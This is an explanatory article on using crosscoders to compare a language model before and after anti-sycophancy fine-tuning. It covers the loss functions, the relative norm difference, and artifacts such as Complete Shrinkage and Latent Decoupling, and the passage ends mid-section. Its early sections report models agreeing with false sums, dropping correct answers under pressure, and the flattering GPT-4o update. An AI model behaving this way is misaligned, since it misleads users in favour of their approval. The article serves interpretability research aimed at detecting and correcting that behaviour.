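# Comparing models with crosscoders to see what anti-sycophancy fine-tuning changed

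## What is anti-sycophancy fine-tuning, and why look inside the model afterwards?

Sycophancy means favouring the user's approval or stated view over accuracy or independent judgement. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers usually finish it by training it towards responses that people rate highly. People often rate agreement highly, which is a common explanation for sycophancy. Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning is further training that aims to make an existing model less sycophantic. Counting how often the fine-tuned model still gives in to users shows whether the training worked, but it is much harder to find out what the training changed inside the network.

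Simple addition gives a clear example of sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on 2,500 false addition statements. One prompt asks for the model's opinion of the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model disagreed with such claims close to 100% of the time. In a second version, a user called John Doe introduces himself as a professor of mathematics, says he agrees with the claim, and then asks the same question. The models then tended to agree with him. Ignorance of arithmetic is a poor explanation, since they reject the same sums when no user endorses them.

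The pressure can also come after the model has answered. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician. The user doubts this and asks whether the model is sure, and the model changes its answer to poet. Ma and colleagues suggested wrong answers in this way to four models with downloadable weights. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers and Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1%.

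Flattery is also a form of sycophancy, but it may be distinct from agreeing with the user, and a model can stop doing one while continuing the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where the model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, from exaggerated praise of the user. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement by whether the model adopts a position, and praise by how positively it rates the position or the person holding it.

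### Ways of training against it

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which the correct response doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They turned labelled items from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. They removed claims that the model could not already judge without the opinion, because training on those would only teach it to agree or disagree at random. After 1,000 training steps, the models repeated the user's view on questions without a correct answer 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the user said, but the smallest model agreed with every one.

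Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took both responses from the model itself. The preferred response is its answer to the plain question, and the dispreferred one is its answer after the user has suggested a wrong option. Results vary a lot between models. Ma and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs that favour keeping a correct answer under pressure, and Llama-3.1-8B gave in 26 to 42 percentage points less often, depending on the dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before training, gave in more often on all four datasets.

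Irpan and colleagues also tested bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which drops the dispreferred response and fine-tunes the model to give its plain-question answer to both versions of the prompt. BCT relies on the plain answer being good. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. It samples a group of answers to one question, each with a guess at how the rest of the group will answer, and rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. This needs no answer key. On the paper's true/false questions, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%.

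### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers have a practical reason to want to know what an update changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

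The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

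OpenAI had both versions of the model and a list of the updates that separated them, but still did not predict the change in behavior. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a research post, opens with the question of whether model diffing, which means comparing two models' internals to find what differs, could have caught it. The post studies other models and does not test this on GPT-4o. The same problem arises after fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, because a sycophancy test covers only the prompts somebody thought to write. A good score does not show how the model will behave on other prompts.

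### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a long vector of numbers called the residual stream passes through the stack. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector's values for one token at one layer are called an activation.

A feature is a property that the model itself represents in its activations, such as the language of the text or whether the user sounds angry. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly the property is present. Take a toy model whose activations have only three numbers. Let (1, 0, 1) be the direction for "this claim is false" and (0, 1, 1) the direction for "the user wants a yes". On the professor's prompt the activation might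 be

2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5).

The third number, 5, mixes the two features, so you can't read either one from it alone. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and real models probably represent many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that the extra features fit because their directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as only a few are active at once.

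A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. From an activation $h$ it computes a long list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and from the list it rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping few latents active. The SAEs in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) allow at most 50 active latents per token. An ideal SAE for the toy model would return 2 and 3 for the two features above and zero for everything else.

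The latents come without labels, so researchers name them afterwards from the text that activates them. A latent may match a real feature, part of one, or nothing in particular. By mid-2024, researchers were using this method to extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A crosscoder extends the method by learning one dictionary of latents for two models at once.

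### Deletion, suppression and rerouting

Suppose the earlier model contained an approval mechanism, an internal computation that turns signs of what would please the user into agreement or praise. Suppose also that the toy feature "the user wants a yes" drives this mechanism. After training, the later model disagrees with the professor. At least three different changes would produce this disagreement.

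In the deletion case, the later model no longer computes the approval feature. The activation on the professor's prompt becomes 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2), so later layers have no approval feature to act on.

Suppression leaves the feature in place and adds a component that cancels its effect, so some people call it an inhibitory wrapper. A lower layer still produces (2, 3, 5). In the simplest case, a higher layer then adds −3 × (0, 1, 1), which again gives (2, 0, 2). Anyone who looked only above that higher layer would see the same numbers as after deletion.

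With rerouting, the activation stays at (2, 3, 5) through all the layers, but later computations use it differently or not at all. For example, a late layer of the earlier model might have used the third number minus the first, 5 − 2 = 3, as its push towards agreement. That difference isolates the approval feature. Training could shrink the weight on it to zero, and the feature would then remain in the activation without affecting the answer.

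All three later models give the professor the same reply, so they get the same score on any test made of prompts like his. On prompts unlike the training examples they should come apart:

- If training deleted the feature, sycophancy should stay low when the user hints at an opinion instead of stating it, or writes in another language.
- A suppressed feature can act again whenever the cancelling component fails to switch on. If that component learned to respond to the wording of the training prompts, new wording should bring sycophancy back, perhaps at close to the earlier model's rate.
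- After rerouting, the kind of answer may matter more than the wording of the prompt. Training on multiple-choice questions could disconnect the feature from the choice between A and B and leave it connected to the tone of an essay review.

These predictions could fail. If the approval feature triggers the cancelling component, suppression will hold wherever the feature appears and will look like deletion in the model's behavior. If the earlier model had a second feature for praise, it would still flatter users after the first was deleted, and an observer could easily mistake this for failed suppression.

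The false sums show that a behavioural test may reveal little about what fine-tuning changed inside the model. Wei and colleagues' training data contained no mathematics, so the near-perfect scores on sums look like broad generalisation, as we would expect from deletion. But the test prompts follow almost the same script as the training prompts, including the user's academic credentials and the choice between "Agree" and "Disagree", so a component that recognised the script would have produced equally good scores.

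There is also direct evidence that similar scores can go with different internals. Besides BCT, Irpan and colleagues tried activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the residual stream. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with suggestion}) - h^{\text{earlier}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\right\|^2,$$

the average squared distance, over layers $l$ and the tokens $t$ at which both prompts end, between the activation in the model under training and the earlier model's activation on the plain question. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. In Gemma 3 4B, the model they examined more closely, ACT kept the activations on the two prompts close together, while BCT drove them further apart. One might guess that ACT comes nearer to deletion. The measurement covers the whole activation, however, and does not single out an approval feature.

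*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested whether a model's internal signal that a claim is false survives anti-sycophancy DPO. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. A simple classifier that detects false claims from the activations worked about as well after training as before, which is good evidence that the models still registered the user's error. In the toy example, though, this signal corresponds to "this claim is false", not "the user wants a yes", so the result is compatible with all three accounts of the approval feature.

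### Is there an approval mechanism at all?

The approval mechanism is a hypothesis, and a model may agree with a user for other reasons. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may be sycophantic for different reasons, one to gain social approval and the other to avoid conflict, so the same fix may not work on both.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that agreeing with a user's factual mistake is mostly ordinary updating on information in the prompt, with too much weight on the user's word. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions that the models answered correctly when asked plainly. Adding a claim in favour of a wrong option changed the models' answers even when the claim came from someone other than the user, and claims from a source presented as credible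 did so far more often than claims from the user. Whether the prompt said that the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference.

The grader result counts against a mechanism that depends on who the audience is. It counts less against one that reacts to the user's opinion, since a habit learned from approval-based rewards could persist whichever audience the prompt names. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so some of the effect is specific to the user. Their questions were factual, so the results don't cover praise.

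If they are even partly right, a lower sycophancy score may reflect stubbornness. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the same suggestion from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions. Training can have the same side effect. After Ma and colleagues' DPO, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 points less often on one fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. Comparing that model before and after training might well reveal a weakened feature, but the feature might represent "someone in the prompt asserts this" and have nothing to do with approval. Prompts in which a textbook or a lookup tool makes the same claim would help distinguish these two possibilities.

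## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of latents that both models share. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for the earlier model and one for the later model, and researchers compare the models mostly by checking how the two vectors differ. If they trained a separate SAE on each model instead, latent 512 in one would be unrelated to latent 512 in the other, and they would have to work out which latents correspond before looking for differences.

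*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a preliminary research note by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the method. It began as a way to study several layers of one model. A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers, so a separate SAE for each layer would have to relearn it, whereas one dictionary for all the layers needs only one latent for it. A model and its fine-tuned version also share most of their features, so Lindsey and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs of models. They hoped that safety reviewers could then concentrate on what had changed since the last version, as programmers do when they review a software update.

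### One code, two reconstructions

To train a crosscoder, researchers first run the same text through both models and record each model's activation at a chosen layer for every token. Most studies choose a layer near the middle. This produces pairs of activations, $h^{\text{earlier}}$ and $h^{\text{later}}$, with both activations in a pair coming from the same token in the same context.

An encoder turns each pair into one sparse code. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the strength of latent $j$ on a token as

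$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{earlier}}\cdot h^{\text{earlier}} + e_j^{\text{later}}\cdot h^{\text{later}} + b_j\right)$$

where the two vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ are weights that the crosscoder learns. Two decoders then rebuild the activations from the same code:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{earlier}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{earlier}} + b^{\text{earlier}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{later}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{later}} + b^{\text{later}}$$

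Here $d_j^{\text{earlier}}$ and $d_j^{\text{later}}$ are the decoder vectors of latent $j$, and the $b$ terms are constant vectors that the decoders add on every token. Apart from the sparsity penalty, training a crosscoder is essentially the same as concatenating the two activations into one vector of twice the length and training an ordinary SAE on it.

The deletion case from the toy model shows how this works. On the professor's prompt the earlier model's activation is (2, 3, 5), and after deletion the later model's is (2, 0, 2). A crosscoder can describe this pair with two latents:

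- "This claim is false" has the decoder vector (1, 0, 1) in both models.
- "The user wants a yes" has the decoder vector (0, 1, 1) in the earlier model and (0, 0, 0) in the later one.

To find the strength of "this claim is false", the encoder can average the first numbers of the two activations, which gives 2. For "the user wants a yes", it can copy the second number of the earlier model's activation, which is 3. Both reconstructions then come out exactly right:

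$$2(1,0,1) + 3(0,1,1) = (2,3,5), \qquad 2(1,0,1) + 3(0,0,0) = (2,0,2)$$

Nobody tells the crosscoder which features exist or which model has them. It starts from random weights, and training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later research update from Anthropic, give the loss for two models. For a single token it is

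$$\|h^{\text{earlier}} - \hat{h}^{\text{earlier}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{later}} - \hat{h}^{\text{later}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{later}}\|\right)$$

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. The squared distances measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model. The sum multiplied by $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Researchers call it an L1 penalty because it adds up the strengths of the active latents instead of counting how many are active. Without a penalty like this, the crosscoder could use hundreds of latents on every token, and few of them would correspond to anything recognisable.

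The penalty multiplies each strength by the sum of the norms of its decoder vectors, because otherwise the crosscoder could cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstructions by halving every $z_j$ and doubling every decoder vector. In the toy example, the reconstruction errors are zero and the penalty is $\lambda$ × [2 × (1.41 + 1.41) + 3 × (1.41 + 0)], or about 9.9$\lambda$.

This design limits what a crosscoder can show about sycophancy in two ways. First, training favors latents that reduce the error on the training text, so if few of the texts contain users with opinions, the crosscoder may have no approval latent, even if the models differ greatly in that respect. Second, each latent has one strength per token, shared by both models, so a single latent can't represent the change when the later model keeps a feature but activates it on different text. Minder and colleagues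 could not tell whether fine-tuning had created a concept or had only changed where an existing one becomes active, which they acknowledge is a significant limitation.

### Why the penalty favours exclusive latents

An exclusive latent has a large decoder vector in only one model. The loss encourages such latents because it adds the two norms separately. An ordinary SAE on the glued-together activations would treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalise its joint norm,

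$$\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{later}}\|^2}$$

This difference has a large effect on small decoder vectors. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has a norm of 0.8 in the earlier model and 0.2 in the later one. The separate sum is 1.0 and the joint norm is about 0.825. Shrinking the later model's vector to zero reduces the separate sum by 0.2 but the joint norm by only about 0.025, roughly an eighth as much. If the small vector contributes only a little to the reconstruction, training with the separate sum can remove it where training with the joint norm would keep it.

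The same holds in general. Let $a$ be the larger norm and $b$ the smaller. The derivative of $a + b$ with respect to $b$ is 1, so the pressure to shrink $b$ stays constant until $b$ reaches zero. The derivative of $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ is $b/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which approaches zero as $b$ does. The joint norm also penalizes sharing less, since a latent with a norm of 1 in both models adds 1.41 to the penalty instead of 2.

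According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a joint norm does not produce exclusive latents. But Lindsey and colleagues found that it gives a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and the number of active latents, and they suggest it for work where model-specific features are unimportant. For model diffing, they used the separate sum. The constant pressure from the separate sum can also produce false exclusive latents for features that both models have, so Minder and colleagues recommend a different sparsity rule called BatchTopK.

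### The relative norm difference

After training, every latent has a pair of norms, and researchers need a single number that says how unequal they are. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{later}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{later}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\|\right)}\right)$$

It is 0 if only the earlier model has a decoder vector, 0.5 if the two norms are equal and 1 if only the later model has one. They class a latent as earlier-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and later-only from 0.9 to 1, and leave the rest unclassified. This means a latent is exclusive to one model if the smaller norm is at most a fifth of the larger one, and shared if it is at least four fifths. Their earlier model is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and their later model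 is the chat model made from it, so they call the exclusive classes "base-only" and "chat-only".

For the latent with norms 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.2 - 0.8}{0.8}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) = 0.125$$

which is just outside the earlier-only class. The later model's norm would have to fall to 0.16 for the latent to qualify. A researcher who looked only at the exclusive latents would never see this one. Yet if it represented the user's wish for approval, it would be an important finding, because wherever the latent is active it adds a quarter as much to the later model's reconstruction as to the earlier model's. Fine-tuning may well weaken a feature without removing it, so the latents between the classes deserve a look too.

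The formula varies between papers. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divides the earlier model's norm by the sum of both norms. For the same latent, that gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. This scale is reversed, so values near 1 indicate latents specific to the earlier model.

| Norm in earlier model | Norm in later model | Relative norm difference | Class | Earlier norm divided by sum |
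|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | earlier-only | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.125 | none | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | shared | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.875 | none | 0.2 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 | later-only | 0 |

Readers who mix up the two conventions will mistake a feature that fine-tuning removed for one it added. From here on, "relative norm difference" means the version in which 0 marks a feature found only in the earlier model and 1 marks a feature found only in the later model.

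The number also depends on the overall scale of the activations. Activations in the chat model that Minder and colleagues studied were generally larger than in the base model, which shifted the whole distribution of latents slightly towards the later-only end. In such a comparison, a value of 0.55 would not be evidence that fine-tuning had strengthened the particular concept a latent represents.

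### What the direction adds

Two decoder vectors of the same length can point in quite different directions, and the relative norm difference ignores this. For shared latents, researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity:

$$\cos\left(d_j^{\text{earlier}}, d_j^{\text{later}}\right) = \frac{d_j^{\text{earlier}} \cdot d_j^{\text{later}}}{\|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\|\,\|d_j^{\text{later}}\|}$$

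The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The comparison makes sense because the later model started as a copy of the earlier one, so a direction is likely to keep its meaning unless training changed it. The cosine is not very informative for exclusive latents, because one of their two vectors is close to zero.

Suppose that "the user wants a yes" had the decoder vector (0, 1, 1) in the earlier model and (0, 1, −1) in the later one. Both have length 1.41, so the relative norm difference is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared. But the cosine between the two vectors is (0 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0. In the toy model, a late layer calculated the push towards agreement as the third number minus the first. At strength 3, the latent adds 3 to that push in the earlier model and subtracts 3 from it in the later one. If the late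 layer had not changed, the same concept would now push the answer towards disagreement, and the norms alone would not show this.

This is why a low cosine is read as a sign that the later model uses a concept differently. Lindsey and colleagues suspected this but had not investigated it in depth. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some support for it using artificial data. They generated activations for two imaginary models with known features, and the further they rotated the shared features between the two, the further the crosscoder's cosines spread toward lower values. So a changed direction can produce a low cosine, but a low cosine can also have other causes. The encoder only requires that a latent's two vectors be useful on the same text, so a latent might combine one feature of the earlier model with an unrelated feature of the later model that occurs in the same places.

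In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low cosines often respond to one specific context and tend to activate on a single token. An approval feature would presumably respond to a much wider range of text, so it would be unusual among them. The threshold for a low cosine also depends on the crosscoder. When Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same pair of models, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 with the L1 penalty, but only 61% did with BatchTopK.

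### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues became the first to use a crosscoder for model diffing, comparing Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer of both models. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and the great majority, which both models shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, or about half a percent of the total.

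Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several that only the base model had were active on conversations between a human and an assistant that went against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One of these responded to people talking to a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it. This suggests that a researcher studying sycophancy could start from the tokens in which the user states an opinion.

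Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, so the two models probably represent those concepts in the same way. A few thousand had a very low or even negative cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. This group is roughly as large as either set of exclusive latents, and checking only the norms would have missed it.

In the follow-up by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret. This is probably because the dictionary has limited space. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive latent has to cover several features to reduce the error as much. Their results on artificial data fit this explanation: exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 latents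 for 450 true features, but the exclusive ones became more active when it had 1,024 latents for 700. Dictionaries for real language models are far too small to hold every feature, so an exclusive latent that responds to flattery might also respond to several other things.

Both models also had about the same number of exclusive latents, which is odd. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning replaced some old concepts with an equal number of new ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who saw the same symmetry, suggest another. They noticed that the exclusive latents they could interpret were active in similar contexts in both models, so many of these latents may describe features that both models have but activate on partly different text. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also responds to the request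 itself. When they generated artificial features that were only sometimes active in both models together, the crosscoder produced matching numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides. If that also happened in the real models, an earlier-only latent does not always mean that fine-tuning deleted a feature. They still regard the symmetry as not fully explained.

Turning a base model into Claude is a much bigger change than making an existing chat model less sycophantic. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that crosscoders work best when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. An alternative for smaller changes is to train an SAE on the earlier model and check which of its latents become more or less active in the later one. Later crosscoder variants, including Delta-Crosscoder, are also meant for small changes.

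### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiment, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Within days of the note, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024) ran a similar comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that anyone can download. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations, and published its weights and the code.

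The main results held up. The latents again formed three groups, and most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative cosine similarities. The symmetry did not reappear, as about 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the asymmetry was peculiar to Gemma or to their training setup.

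They also measured how faithfully the crosscoder reconstructed each model's activations. With an average of 81 latents active per token, the reconstructions accounted for about 78% of the variation in each model's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the models recovered about 95% of the text prediction performance they would lose if the activations were all zeros. These figures are good enough for exploratory work, but the comparison would miss a change that lies entirely in the remaining 22% or so of the variation.

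Chat models expect special tokens around each message, but Gemma's official format often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns with plain words instead. They worried that this might hide some chat features, which may be most active on those special tokens. A comparison before and after anti-sycophancy fine-tuning should mostly avoid this problem, since both versions are normally chat models and can read the same format.

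Kissane and colleagues inspected only a handful of latents. One from the base model's group seemed to respond when an assistant begins its reply, and one from the chat model's group responded at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. They wondered whether fine-tuning has to delete outdated representations of such exchanges and replace them. The pair is equally consistent with a single feature that fine-tuning moved by a few tokens. A reader's comment below the post suggests another explanation for base-only latents. If fine-tuning made a feature active on every token, the crosscoder could fold it into the constant vector that it adds for the chat model. The latent would then look exclusive to the base model, as if fine-tuning had deleted the feature.

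The number of exclusive latents varies considerably between studies of the same models. Minder and colleagues reclassified the latents in the published Gemma crosscoder using their own cut-offs and found 265 chat-only, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 unclassified. They then trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, with 73,728 latents and Gemma's official chat format. It had 3,176 chat-only latents, or 4.3% of the dictionary, compared with 1.6% in the published one. They suggest that the larger dictionary and the chat format may account for the difference. Because both crosscoders compared the same two models, the extra latents can't reflect any additional change from fine-tuning. A count of exclusive latents is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

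## When does a difference come from the crosscoder rather than the models?

About two thirds of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the larger L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B represent something that the base model also has. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*, traces such false latents to two errors caused by the L1 penalty, which it names Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. Both errors can also occur in the opposite direction, so a crosscoder can show an earlier-only latent for an approval feature that the later model still has.

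### Complete Shrinkage

The constant pressure of the L1 penalty can shrink a weak feature's decoder vector to zero in a model that still has the feature. A case with one dimension shows when this happens. Suppose a feature has strength $c$ in one of the models, and the latent for it has strength 1 whenever the feature is present. The decoder vector for that model is then a single number $d$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, that model's part of the loss is

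$$(c - d)^2 + 0.6\,d$$

The derivative, $-2(c-d) + 0.6$, is zero at $d = c - 0.3$. When $c$ is below 0.3, this value would be negative, so the best choice is $d = 0$.

Suppose that anti-sycophancy training weakens the approval feature from 1.0 to 0.3. The crosscoder gives it a decoder of size 0.7 in the earlier model and 0 in the later one. The true strengths give a relative norm difference of 0.15, which is outside every class, but the decoders give exactly 0. A researcher would report that training deleted the feature, even though it keeps 30% of its strength. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the later model's reconstruction error.

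The latent can be misclassified even if the decoder doesn't reach zero. It counts as earlier-only once the later decoder is at most a fifth of 0.7, or 0.14, which happens when the feature's strength in the later model drops to 0.44. In this example, training that removed 56% of the feature would look like deletion, while without the penalty it would have to remove 80%. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the distortion but also reduces sparsity.

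Shrinkage affects the model in which the feature is weaker. Minder and colleagues were looking for concepts that chat training had added, so their main risk was false additions. Anti-sycophancy training is more likely to weaken an approval feature than to strengthen it, so the same error would tend to produce false deletions, where a weakened feature looks as if it had been removed.

### Latent Decoupling

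The second error can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. It arises when the two models use the same direction for a concept but activate it on partly different text. Suppose the approval feature has the direction (0, 1, 1) in both models, with these strengths:

| Text | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| The user states an opinion | 3 | 3 |
| The user hints at an opinion | 3 | 0 |
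| The user asks for comments on an essay | 0 | 3 |

The clearest description would use three latents: one shared by both models for stated opinions, one exclusive to the earlier model for hints, and one exclusive to the later model for essays. But two latents can reconstruct the same activations. One is exclusive to the earlier model and active on stated opinions and hints, and the other is exclusive to the later model and active on stated opinions and essays.

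The L1 penalty is the same for both descriptions. On a stated opinion, the shared latent adds 3 × (1.41 + 1.41), or about 8.5, to the penalty. The two exclusive latents add 3 × 1.41 each, for the same total. The second description also needs one fewer latent, which is an advantage when the dictionary is too small. A researcher who found the two exclusive latents might conclude that training had deleted the approval feature and built a new one, although nothing had changed on stated opinions.

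Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the base-only decoder vectors with the chat-only ones, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different text, and some pairs were almost never strongly active together. The pairs that are active on the same text fit Latent Decoupling. The others suggest that both models encode a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Neither kind of pair would support a claim that the earlier model's concept is gone.

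### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to find the false latents. It takes a chat-only latent's decoder vector from the chat model, weights it by the latent's strength on each token, and finds the multiple that best fits a target in each model. If the best multiple is similar in both models, the latent isn't specific to the chat model.

For latent $j$, with strength $z_j(x_i)$ on token $i$ and target vector $y_i$, the multiple is

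$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{later}} - y_i \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{later}}\cdot y_i}{\|d_j^{\text{later}}\|^2 \sum_i z_j(x_i)^2}$$

The closed form on the right makes $\beta_j$ quick to compute. In one special case, the decoder vector has length 1, the latent is either off or on at strength 1, and the target contains the concept either at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta_j$ is $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept.

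The two errors leave the concept in different places, so the test uses two targets. After Complete Shrinkage, the concept is in the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The first target is therefore the reconstruction error, with latent $j$ itself left out of the reconstruction:

$$y_i^{\varepsilon} = h(x_i) - \Big(\sum_{k \neq j} z_k(x_i)\, d_k + b\Big)$$

Leaving out latent $j$ matters because its contribution would otherwise already be subtracted in the chat model, and the comparison would be meaningless. After Latent Decoupling, other latents have reconstructed the concept, so the second target is the full reconstruction, $y_i^{r} = \hat{h}(x_i)$. Each target gives one ratio:

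$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{earlier}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{later}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{earlier}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{later}}}$$

Both ratios should be near 0 for a latent that only the chat model has, and near 1 for a shared one. A high error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ points to Complete Shrinkage and a high reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ to Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

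### BatchTopK and the Gemma experiment

BatchTopK removes the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. For every token in a training batch, it multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two decoder norms, then ranks these products across the batch. With a limit of 100 latents per token and a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the 100$n$ highest and sets the rest to zero, so some tokens get more than 100 active latents and others get fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

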